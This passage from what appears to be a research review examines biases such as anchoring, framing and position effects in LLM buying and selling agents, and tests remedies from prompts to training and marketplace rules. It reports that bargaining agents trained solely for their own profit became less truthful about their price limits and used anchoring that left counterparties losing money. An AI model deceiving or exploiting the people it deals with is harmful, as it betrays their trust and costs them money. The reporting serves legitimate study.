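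An outside observer could look for deliberate targeting by requesting the same page many times in one day, both as an ordinary browser and as a known shopping agent, and comparing the prices and descriptions. That comparison would miss a merchant that chose its wording with agents in mind but shows everyone the same page. To detect this, the observer would need the merchant's records of which descriptions it tried, who bought under each, and why it kept the final one.

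## Whether reasoning, warnings and self-review correct an agent's choices

A firm that uses another company's model usually can't retrain it, but the firm can give the model more time to reason, warn it about a bias, rewrite the information it receives or ask it to review its own choices.

### Why longer reasoning might help, and why it might not

Reasoning helps when it turns different descriptions into the same numbers. If one supplier offers printer toner at 80 dollars with 10% off and 6 dollars for delivery, and another at 78 dollars delivered, writing out the first total, 80 − 8 + 6 = 78, shows that the offers are equal. A model can likewise compare gambles by calculating their expected values. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models chose among gambles almost fully rationally when they reasoned step by step, but that without such reasoning their choices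 were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

Reasoning does little to correct anchoring if it starts from the anchor. Suppose an agent values a used desk that the seller lists at 400 dollars. It reasons that sellers usually add about 25% to leave room for haggling, so the desk is worth 320. If the seller had listed it at 300, the same reasoning would give 240. Further steps won't close this gap unless one of them brings in an independent figure, such as the price of similar desks sold last month.

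A model's written reasoning also doesn't fully control its answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces anchoring to pathways inside the model through which an irrelevant number changes the model's ranking of possible answers. When Qwen3-4B played a heroin user in an example from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), it wrote that it would prefer 14 dollars today, gave a reason, and then chose to wait 19 days for 280 dollars.

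### Raising the reasoning budget

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* describes an October 2026 test of whether more reasoning reduces bias. It used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of what it has already cost), availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for an existing belief). Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with the manipulation, such as an added anchor. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, and the bias score was

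(average answer with manipulation − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1),

with the sign set so that a positive score meant a shift in the human direction. A move from option 5 to option 7 on the longer scale would score 0.2.

The experiment used seven models from four families and 12,350 calls, and it compared answers with and without reasoning within each family. Thinking can be turned off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but not in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3's thinking model, so those two were compared with chat models from the same families. The reasoning models had limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, and the table shows the average number they actually used.

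| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the limit had much less effect than it seemed to, because GPT-5.1 reasoned for the same short time under every limit and the two open models often exceeded the lowest one. The analysis therefore used the actual token counts, but it doesn't show what would happen if these models reasoned for ten times as long.

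Within the range tested, more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. The reasoning models' answers shifted slightly more than those of the models they were compared with, by 0.031 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163.

Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the anchoring score in all five anchoring scenarios, by an average of 0.015, or about 9% of the effect. DeepSeek-V3's score rose instead. With only five scenarios, the reduction was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.057). The instruction is easy to add, but most of the anchoring remained.

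### Telling a model to ignore a number

Direct instructions have usually done little to reduce anchoring, though much of the evidence is old. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o 12 questions that included someone's prediction. One asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon, given the previous Sunday's temperature of 68°F and a prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. The table shows the difference in degrees between the models' average answers with the two predictions.

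| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12.7 | 15.3 |
| Reason step by step | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| State general principles first | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Ignore the prediction | 13.9 | 15.6 |
| Reflect on the answer | 15.0 | 14.9 |

Even with the instruction to ignore the forecast, the answers remained almost as far apart as the predictions. A model that followed the instruction would have given about the same answer after either prediction. Using a forecast is not in itself a mistake, however, and the instruction described the forecast's source as an expert.

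A model told to ignore a piece of information may be unable to work out what it would have answered without it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt left out race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blind answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds. The difference grew to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. The instructions reduced some of the average bias between groups, but they made individual decisions less like the blind ones.

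Sending the question to a fresh copy of the model, without the unwanted details, solves this problem because the copy has never seen them. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool to do this, but GPT-4.1 used it in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender. Their study did not test prices. A buying agent could likewise ask a fresh copy to value the desk from its description and recent sales, without the 400-dollar listing. Since an asking price can carry real information, the blind value would be a check on the agent's estimate rather than a replacement for it.

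Newer models respond to instructions to set information aside, but not precisely. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) told models how a situation had turned out and asked how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. An instruction to set the outcome aside lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 percentage points. With that instruction, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates than when they did not know the outcome. They may have overcorrected, though Jhang notes that the wording of the question could also explain the difference.

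A prompt can work better when it leads the model to a calculation. In *AIM-Bench* (2025), Zhao, Xie and colleagues had models decide how much stock to order for a single selling period. Suppose a shop buys an item for 3 dollars and sells it for 12, unsold items are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The best order is 225, because running short costs more than having some left over. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 150. Zhao and colleagues measured this pull with an anchoring factor α in the formula

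order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

A prompt that encouraged slow, deliberate thinking reduced Qwen2.5-72B's factor from 0.70 to 0.255, which would raise its order in the example from about 173 to 206. The warned buyers in the negotiation experiment by Takenami and colleagues also did better, but their warning came with advice on what to offer. In both cases, the prompt contained more than an instruction to resist a bias.

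### Asking for more than one number

Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. Its average answer to the Ottawa question was 68.5, close to the 68 it gave without any prediction. This worked for the eight of 12 questions where the predictions lay on either side of the model's original answer. In the other four, both predictions shifted the answer in the same direction, and GPT-4's answer to the combined prompt fell between its two anchored answers. A buyer could therefore benefit from a second price from an independent source, but not from one the seller chose.

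Jhang tested a related method, in which the model gives five estimates with a weight for each and the weighted average is used as its answer. In the anchoring test, the prompt included a high or low number and said it came from an unrelated random-number generator. The high number was 2.25 times the low one. Qwen3-8B's answers were typically about 115% higher after the high number than after the low one with a single estimate, and about 32% higher with five. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap grew from about 3% to 17%. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed little anchoring with a single estimate, although GPT-6.1 Sol could recall many of the answers, which left less room for an anchor to affect its estimates.

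Across all the biases, Jhang planned 45 formal tests, not all of which compared one estimate with five. Eleven showed a reliable effect, and only one effect, a harmful one, was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as important. When gpt-oss-120b already knew that something had happened, the probability it gave for that outcome was 10.7 points further from 100% with five estimates than with one.

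A follow-up found that asking for weights widened the gap between answers to positive and negative descriptions of the same facts by 3.9 points, compared with asking for estimates alone. Using the weights in the average made almost no difference. A short worked calculation brought the error close to zero.

### Rewriting the odds

Zhang and colleagues, whose test of high-stakes advice appeared in the section on gain and loss wording, also tested remedies on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 32 scenarios written in a conversational style. One remedy changed the information the model received by stating both probabilities in a standard form, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. Another told the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them.

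| Prompt | Advice changed between gain and loss wording |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.2% |
| Instruction to work out both probabilities | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% |

When the prompts stated both probabilities, switching the frame changed the advice about as often as repeating an identical prompt did. Stating both therefore removed almost all of the measured effect, largely by making the two prompts alike. The model may be just as sensitive to wording as before, and the effect could return whenever a prompt states only one of the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also caution that consistent advice can still be bad.

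Software could do something similar for a buying agent by converting every offer to a total price, a delivery date and a return rate before the model reads it. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" would then look the same. Vague praise can't be converted this way, so the software would have to leave it out or pass it on unchanged.

### Why the findings on reasoning disagree

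Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made steady choices whether the wording described gains or losses. The reasoning-budget experiment also tested these two models, so the choice of models can't fully explain why one study found resistance to framing and the other did not.

Ge and colleagues' gambles could be settled by calculation, while the management scenarios called for judgement. A similar difference could explain why reasoning is less effective against anchoring, since a model that lacks the price of a desk cannot calculate it from a formula.

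The measures also differed. In the reasoning-budget experiment, the average framing score was −0.336, meaning the wording moved the models' answers by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction from people's. A study that tested only for the human pattern could have classified this as resistance to framing.

The overall score in that experiment may count some sensible choices as bias. The loss-aversion scenarios produced the largest reversal, −0.586, but the paper suggests that an agent maximising expected value would make the same choices. If so, the two versions of those scenarios were not equivalent. Reasoning that led to more of these choices would then make a model look worse and could hide an improvement on another bias.

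Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that reasoning reduces anchoring to some extent, but their results are weak evidence for this. They tested 11 models on 100 questions. In one, models were asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The smallest model was clearly anchored on 61% of the questions, GPT-4o on 27%, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B (in thinking mode) on 25% and 22%. The difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 is about two questions, and the models also differ in size and training. On the 40 questions with a plainly irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

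### Correcting an answer and correcting a disposition

An agent that notices a contradiction in its answers can fix it without becoming more consistent in general. Suppose an agent would pay 10 dollars for a mug but sell one for 6, and settles on 8 when it sees both prices. If it then offers to pay 20 dollars for an umbrella and sell one for 13, it has corrected its answer about the mug but still has the disposition that produced the error. If it had corrected the disposition, it would also price other goods consistently, including in later conversations, without a reminder.

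If a model's weights don't change, a correction made in one conversation can carry over to the next only through something outside the model, such as a stored note. No published experiment appears to have shown a model its own contradictory prices or choices, let it revise them, and then tested it on different goods in a new conversation. It is therefore unknown whether agents can correct themselves in this way.

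Models can reconcile their answers when they see them together. In the Dutch book experiment described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became almost fully consistent when it gave all of them in one conversation. But this doesn't show whether the model would stay consistent in the next conversation, where it cannot see its earlier answers. An agent's resolutions can be short-lived. Anthropic's office shop agent announced the end of discount codes and was offering them again within days.

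Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview tended to stick to their earlier answers but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A model that changes its price after a challenge may therefore be yielding to pressure instead of recognising a mistake. To tell the difference, an experimenter would also have to challenge consistent prices and see whether the model changed those too.

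In Ouyang and Sui's simulated markets, each trading agent reviewed three practice rounds, considered whether it had bought above the share's value or sold below it, and wrote rules for itself. The program fed these notes back to the agent in later rounds. Prices in some of the markets still strayed far from the share's value. Every agent did the review, so the experiment can't show whether it improved their trading.

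*TrustTrade* (2026) compares trading agents with and without memory and reflection. Its system tracks whether recent returns are improving or getting worse and relies less on strategies that are doing worse. This substantially reduced risk and slightly reduced returns. An agent that becomes more cautious in this way can still value the same share differently when the description changes.

Stored lessons can also make an agent's choices worse. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 recent models on 256 invented tasks, each with two tools and a log of past runs showing that one tool was clearly more reliable. In one condition, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson along with the full log. The fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with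 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because a recent failure can be a sign of a new fault. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it included a statement that they were. The effect also varied greatly by model. It was small or absent in the Claude and GPT models, but larger in six others, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7.

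Wrong choices fell to 7.5% when the instruction for writing the lesson also told the model to judge the decision by what was known at the time, and to 3.1% when a neutral instruction allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. A trading agent would need similarly careful instructions, since chance can make a good purchase lose money or a bad one make money.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a wrong lesson can reinforce itself and affect thousands of later decisions. One remedy it describes is to make the agent cite specific past events for each lesson. Before recording that a supplier overcharges, for example, a purchasing agent would have to list the orders that prove it. This could stop the agent from generalizing from one unlucky purchase. Citing events would be less useful against a framing effect, because each order can look reasonable on its own, and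 the contradiction appears only when somebody compares two orders for the same item.

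## What developers, deployers and marketplaces have changed

A warning or a stored lesson affects an agent only while it is in the prompt, and even then it may not work. *Framing Matters* (2026) found that instructions in the system prompt made some models less sensitive to framing, but that prompt instructions were unreliable across models and types of framing. More lasting corrections change the model, the software around it or the marketplace. The developer usually pays to change the model, the deploying firm pays for the software, and the marketplace and its sellers pay to change the listings.

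### Training a model to have chosen preferences

Buchanan and Foster, whose consistency tests appeared earlier, also retrained Llama 3.1 8B to have an attitude to risk that they had chosen. They scored a portfolio with an expected return of μ and a standard deviation of σ, both in percent, as

*V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 14% with a standard deviation of 45%. With β at 0.0001, the portfolios score 9.95 and 13.78, so the investor takes the second. With β at 0.0045, they score 7.75 and 4.01, so the investor takes the first.

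Training adjusted the model until the gap between its token scores for "A" and "B" matched a multiple of the difference in *V*. On portfolios that were not in the training data, the model behaved as if β were 0.000087 when the target was 0.0001, and 0.00456 when the target was 0.0045. (The paper says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but its own standard errors put them outside.)

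Matching the target did not by itself make the model consistent. The table uses the same test scores as before, where 1 means the model fully satisfied the axiom.

| Training | Target β | Identical portfolios | Worse third option added | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |
| Risk target only | 0.0045 | 0.997 | 0.587 | 0.999 |
| Risk target only | 0.0001 | 0.606 | 0.355 | 1.000 |
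| Risk target and consistency | 0.0045 | 0.987 | 0.800 | 0.958 |
| Risk target and consistency | 0.0001 | 0.994 | 0.948 | 1.000 |

After training on the risk target alone, adding a worse third option changed the model's odds between the other two portfolios much more than before training. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for preferring one of two identical portfolios, for changing preference when the labels swapped places, and for reacting to a worse third option. With these penalties, most of the scores rose again, except for transitivity at the higher target, where 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios now produced circular preferences.

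Part of the initial drop probably comes from the measure. Training made the model's scores respond at least 17 times more strongly to the portfolios, and a stronger response tends to lower the score for the third option. This can't explain the recovery from 0.587 to 0.800, because those two versions responded about equally strongly. The comparison at the lower target is less controlled, since Buchanan and Foster also enlarged the training data and trained for longer.

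The two final training runs took about 0.9 and 2.5 hours, so a firm that uses an open model could do this training itself. It would have to repeat the training for each new model. Nobody has shown that consistency learned on one-token portfolio choices carries over to shopping or bargaining.

### Penalising probabilities that a trader could profit from

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* argues that ordinary training creates some inconsistencies. Suppose half of writers assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it tend to write more formally. A model that predicts their text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 60% after a formal question and 40% after an informal one. A trader could then buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the model for 40 cents and sell it back for 60. More data or a larger model would not close this gap, because training to predict text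 never compares the two answers. The proof covers only models trained purely on prediction, so later training could still change the result.

The proposed remedy adds the missing comparison to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = task error + λ × trader's guaranteed profit + μ × squared error on known facts.

Here λ and μ are the weights on the two extra terms. If the model assigns probability *p* to a claim and *q* to its negation, the trader's profit per unit staked is |*p* + *q* − 1|/2. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, give a profit of 0.1. If the model assigns probability *p*₁ to a claim in one question format and *p*₂ to the same claim in another, the profit is |*p*₁ − *p*₂|/2. The experiment used a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

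The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B ten times with different random seeds. An ablation then left out the trader term to see what it contributed. The table shows median profit on claims and their opposites, and mean profit across formats.

| Training | Claim and its opposite | Same claim in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Task only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task and known facts | 0.118 | 0.137 |
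| Task, known facts and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The trader term accounts for all of the improvement across formats. For claims and their opposites, part of the improvement came from the known-facts term, because a model that learns that a claim is true and its opposite false will also give the two probabilities that add up to something closer to 1. The trader term did not make the model less accurate. The model trained with it answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% after training on the task alone.

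The known-facts term is still necessary. In an earlier experiment without it, half of the runs with a trader produced models whose probabilities were consistent with each other but uninformative, either all close to 50% or extreme and unrelated to the truth.

The method also worked on a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, where it halved the profit across formats. The improvement partly carried over to a phrasing of negation that was not in the training data. At 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed, but a small follow-up with different weights avoided this. Even before the extra training, the 7B model was nearly certain of most of its answers, which also makes it look consistent because 100% and 0% always add up to 100%.

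This is the clearest case of training that removes an inconsistency, but the experiments used small models and factual claims. Equivalent training for a shopping agent would penalise the agent for valuing the same hotel room differently under two descriptions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalties based on theories of rational choice, but does not train a model with them.

### Training agents to bargain for profit

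In other experiments, researchers have trained agents to make better deals. An agent can become more profitable by no longer contradicting itself, but also by bargaining harder or misleading the other side.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then bargained against GPT-4.1 in reinforcement learning. The reward depended on using the negotiation tools correctly and on the share of the surplus. A consistency term lowered the reward if the agent accepted a worse offer than one it had already rejected, or proposed worse terms than the other side had already rejected.

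The table gives a selection of the results. An impossible deal is one where the buyer's limit is below the seller's.

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of surplus against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's acceptance of impossible deals with o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

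Imitation made the agents hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning largely undid this. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. Suppose a seller's cost is 100 dollars and the buyer's last offer is 95. Accepting loses 5 dollars and refusing loses nothing, but the reward's surplus term was zero for both. The consistency term didn't correct this, because a seller can accept 95 without having rejected anything better. The main results cover surplus, deals and broken limits, so they don't show whether the agents became less likely to accept offers worse than those they had rejected.

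In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalised selling below cost. Their seller, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had seven messages to divide among three buyers with different secret budgets. If it made a deal, its reward was its share of the gap between its cost and the list price. It received zero without a deal, and −1 if it offered or accepted a price below cost or broke the format rules.

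| On products not used in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to sell below cost | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 35.5% | 82.8% |
| Share of the gap captured in a deal | 5% | 70% |
| Deals made with the highest-budget buyer | 57.1% | 99.5% |

The seller learned not to sell below cost within the first 12 of 72 training steps, long before it learned to get good prices. It still never sold below cost when Liu and colleagues added two buyers, changed the budgets and varied the buyer models. The training made a lasting correction to this fault, but selling below cost is different from valuing the same item in two ways, and they did not test whether the trained seller's prices changed with the wording of a buyer's messages.

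The researchers found that the trained seller had learned to use anchors. In one example, a stroller accessory cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. Before training, the seller talked to one buyer and sold for $19.00. After training, it repeatedly asked for the list price, and a buyer who had opened at $10.45 raised its bid to $18.00 and then $32.50. Whether the buyer was anchored or made a reasonable inference, the training helped the seller take more of the surplus and gave the buyer no protection.

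Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based only on its own share of the surplus. When the trained side knew both sides' price limits, training a buyer lowered the price by 45% of the surplus, and training a seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. The method that produced the 47% increase pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

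The trained agents also became less truthful about their own limits. GPT-5.2 rated their truthfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and the ratings fell by 0.35 for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues blocked all messages and allowed only numerical offers, the trained buyer's price advantage nearly disappeared. The trained seller kept its advantage but closed only 2.5% of deals in one condition, down from 63%.

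When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the same model as both buyer and seller, prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed, so total welfare fell by up to 14% of the available surplus. Nothing in the reward made the agents treat equivalent offers alike, and the researchers did not test whether they did. Trained agents made higher profits when bargaining against untrained ones, at their counterparties' expense.

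### Limits and checks outside the model

A firm that deploys an agent can use ordinary software to block some mistakes. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a program rejected any bid above the buyer's budget and made the model try again, so buyers could not overspend. They did this to make the buyers realistic and did not test it as a remedy. The sellers had no such block, and the share of negotiations in which they tried to sell below cost ranged across the 12 untrained models from 0% (GPT-5.1 with high reasoning) to 38.3% (a Qwen3 model without reasoning). A hard limit is therefore most useful to a firm that uses a small, cheap model.

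A price limit doesn't correct anchoring if the anchored price is still within the limit. The limit also has to come from the principal or from independent prices, because if the agent sets it after seeing the seller's price, the anchor may raise the limit too.

Software can also adjust a model's probabilities. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* tested a program that replaces them with the nearest consistent ones, for example by changing 0.7 and 0.5 for a claim and its opposite to 0.6 and 0.4. Across such pairs, the share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. When the program made the probabilities for two wordings of the same claim agree, the share fell from 50.0% to 46.8%.

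That fall is compatible with a theorem in the same paper, under which this adjustment always reduces the squared error. Suppose a claim is true and the model gives it a probability of 55% in one wording and 35% in the other. The program changes both to 45%, which lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605. But the probabilities now favor the wrong answer in both wordings instead of one. Similarly, a purchasing agent that averages two inconsistent valuations can end up with a consistent valuation that is still wrong.

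For simple arithmetic, such as adding delivery charges or checking a cost, a program is the more obvious choice. Anthropic's office shop, for example, began requiring cost checks. Bergemann and colleagues told each agent to calculate its own gain before every offer. In their tournament of five untrained models, each model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations where a deal was possible. They did not run the tournament without that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

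The principal can also approve each purchase, which should catch an item that is plainly wrong or a price far above what the principal expected. Approval is less likely to catch a moderate anchoring effect, because the principal sees only the final price. The employees in Anthropic's market for used belongings did not notice when a weaker model got them worse prices. In Affonso's simulation, letting consumers override half of the agent's choices reduced their losses, but this assumed they could recognise a better product.

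Approval also takes time. If an employee paid 30 dollars an hour spends one minute checking a purchase, the check costs 50 cents. If one check in ten prevents a 3-dollar overpayment, each check saves an average of 30 cents. A firm would do better to require approval only for expensive or unusual purchases.

### What marketplaces could change

Randomising the order of listings prevents one seller from always benefiting from the top place, but it does not stop an agent from choosing by position, and it can make the buyer worse off. Suppose three sellers offer the same printer for 100, 103 and 110 dollars, and the agent always takes the first one listed. It pays 100 dollars if the marketplace sorts by price, lowest first, but about 104 on average if the order is random. Ranking by quality similarly protected buyers in Affonso's simulation because it put better offers where agents were more likely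 to choose them.

The firm that runs the agent can get more from changing the order itself. Buchanan and Foster showed every pair of portfolios in both orders. Suppose the model's scores favour printer A over printer B by *v*, and the first place adds *b* to a printer's score. The first printer's lead over the second is *v* + *b* when A comes first and −*v* + *b* when B does. Half the difference between these leads is

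[(*v* + *b*) − (−*v* + *b*)] / 2 = *v*,

so the effect of position cancels out. If *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 2, the agent takes whichever printer comes first, but the calculation correctly favours A.

This works if being listed first changes a product's score by the same amount in both orders, and it doubles the number of calls to the model. A longer list would need more calls to put every product in every position. A firm without access to the scores could ask the question in both orders and, if the answers differ, take the cheaper product. Researchers routinely swap the order when they measure models, but evidence is lacking that commercial shopping agents or marketplaces do so.

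Marketplaces could also require sellers to give the total price, delivery date and specifications in separate fields, so that buyers' software would not have to standardize each offer. Bergemann and colleagues used a similar format for bargaining, separating binding offers from persuasive messages. This made it clear which prices were binding, but a high opening price can still act as an anchor in a structured field. In their tournament, o3 opened at about three times its cost when selling, compared with about twice for the other models, and captured the largest share of the surplus, 77%. Other differences in how it bargained may also have contributed.

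Structured data therefore helps more with differences in wording than with differences in opening prices. The tests of advice described earlier support standard fields for facts such as return rates, but testing those fields in a live marketplace would have to involve comparing purchases from the same sellers with and without them.

### Stated targets and incentives

No major developer appears to have published a target for how much an agent's price or choice may change with framing, an anchor or the order of options, and marketplaces' rules for shopping agents do not appear to set one. Published results for trading agents mostly cover other measures, such as the final bank balance in Vending-Bench 2 or the prices and satisfaction ratings in Anthropic's used-goods market. A model could do well on these measures and still pay more when a seller rewords an offer.

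Common training methods don't guarantee consistency. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers, usually relies on a second model that gives each answer a single score. For a given prompt, ranking by these scores cannot put answer A above B, B above C, and C above A, but the trained agent can still choose differently when the prompt changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that newer methods relax the assumption behind the scores, and that no study has run the standard tests for contradictory choices on the models those methods produce.

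The principal has the most direct reason to want a correction, but its incentive depends on how much it buys. A household that overpays by 3 dollars on 50 purchases loses 150 dollars and probably can't afford to test its agent, while a firm that overpays on thousands of purchases can. Large buyers can also spot the problem more easily because they can compare prices across many orders.

Developers would benefit from making their models more consistent if customers chose models on that basis, but customers can't do that without published measurements. A developer whose models act for both buyers and sellers has less incentive to fix pricing errors, because a price that is 3 dollars too high hurts one customer and helps another. It has a stronger reason to prevent failed deals, which cost both sides money. Training each agent only for its own profit can backfire by causing deals to fail, as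 it did for Miceli-Barone and colleagues.

Sellers who benefit from persuasive wording or high opening prices have a reason to leave agents as they are, while sellers with better or cheaper products lose sales to those sellers. A marketplace has mixed incentives. If it charges a 10% commission, it earns an extra 30 cents when an agent overpays by 3 dollars, and it can charge more for the top place when agents favour it. But it loses the whole commission if the principal notices the bad prices and sends the agent to another marketplace.
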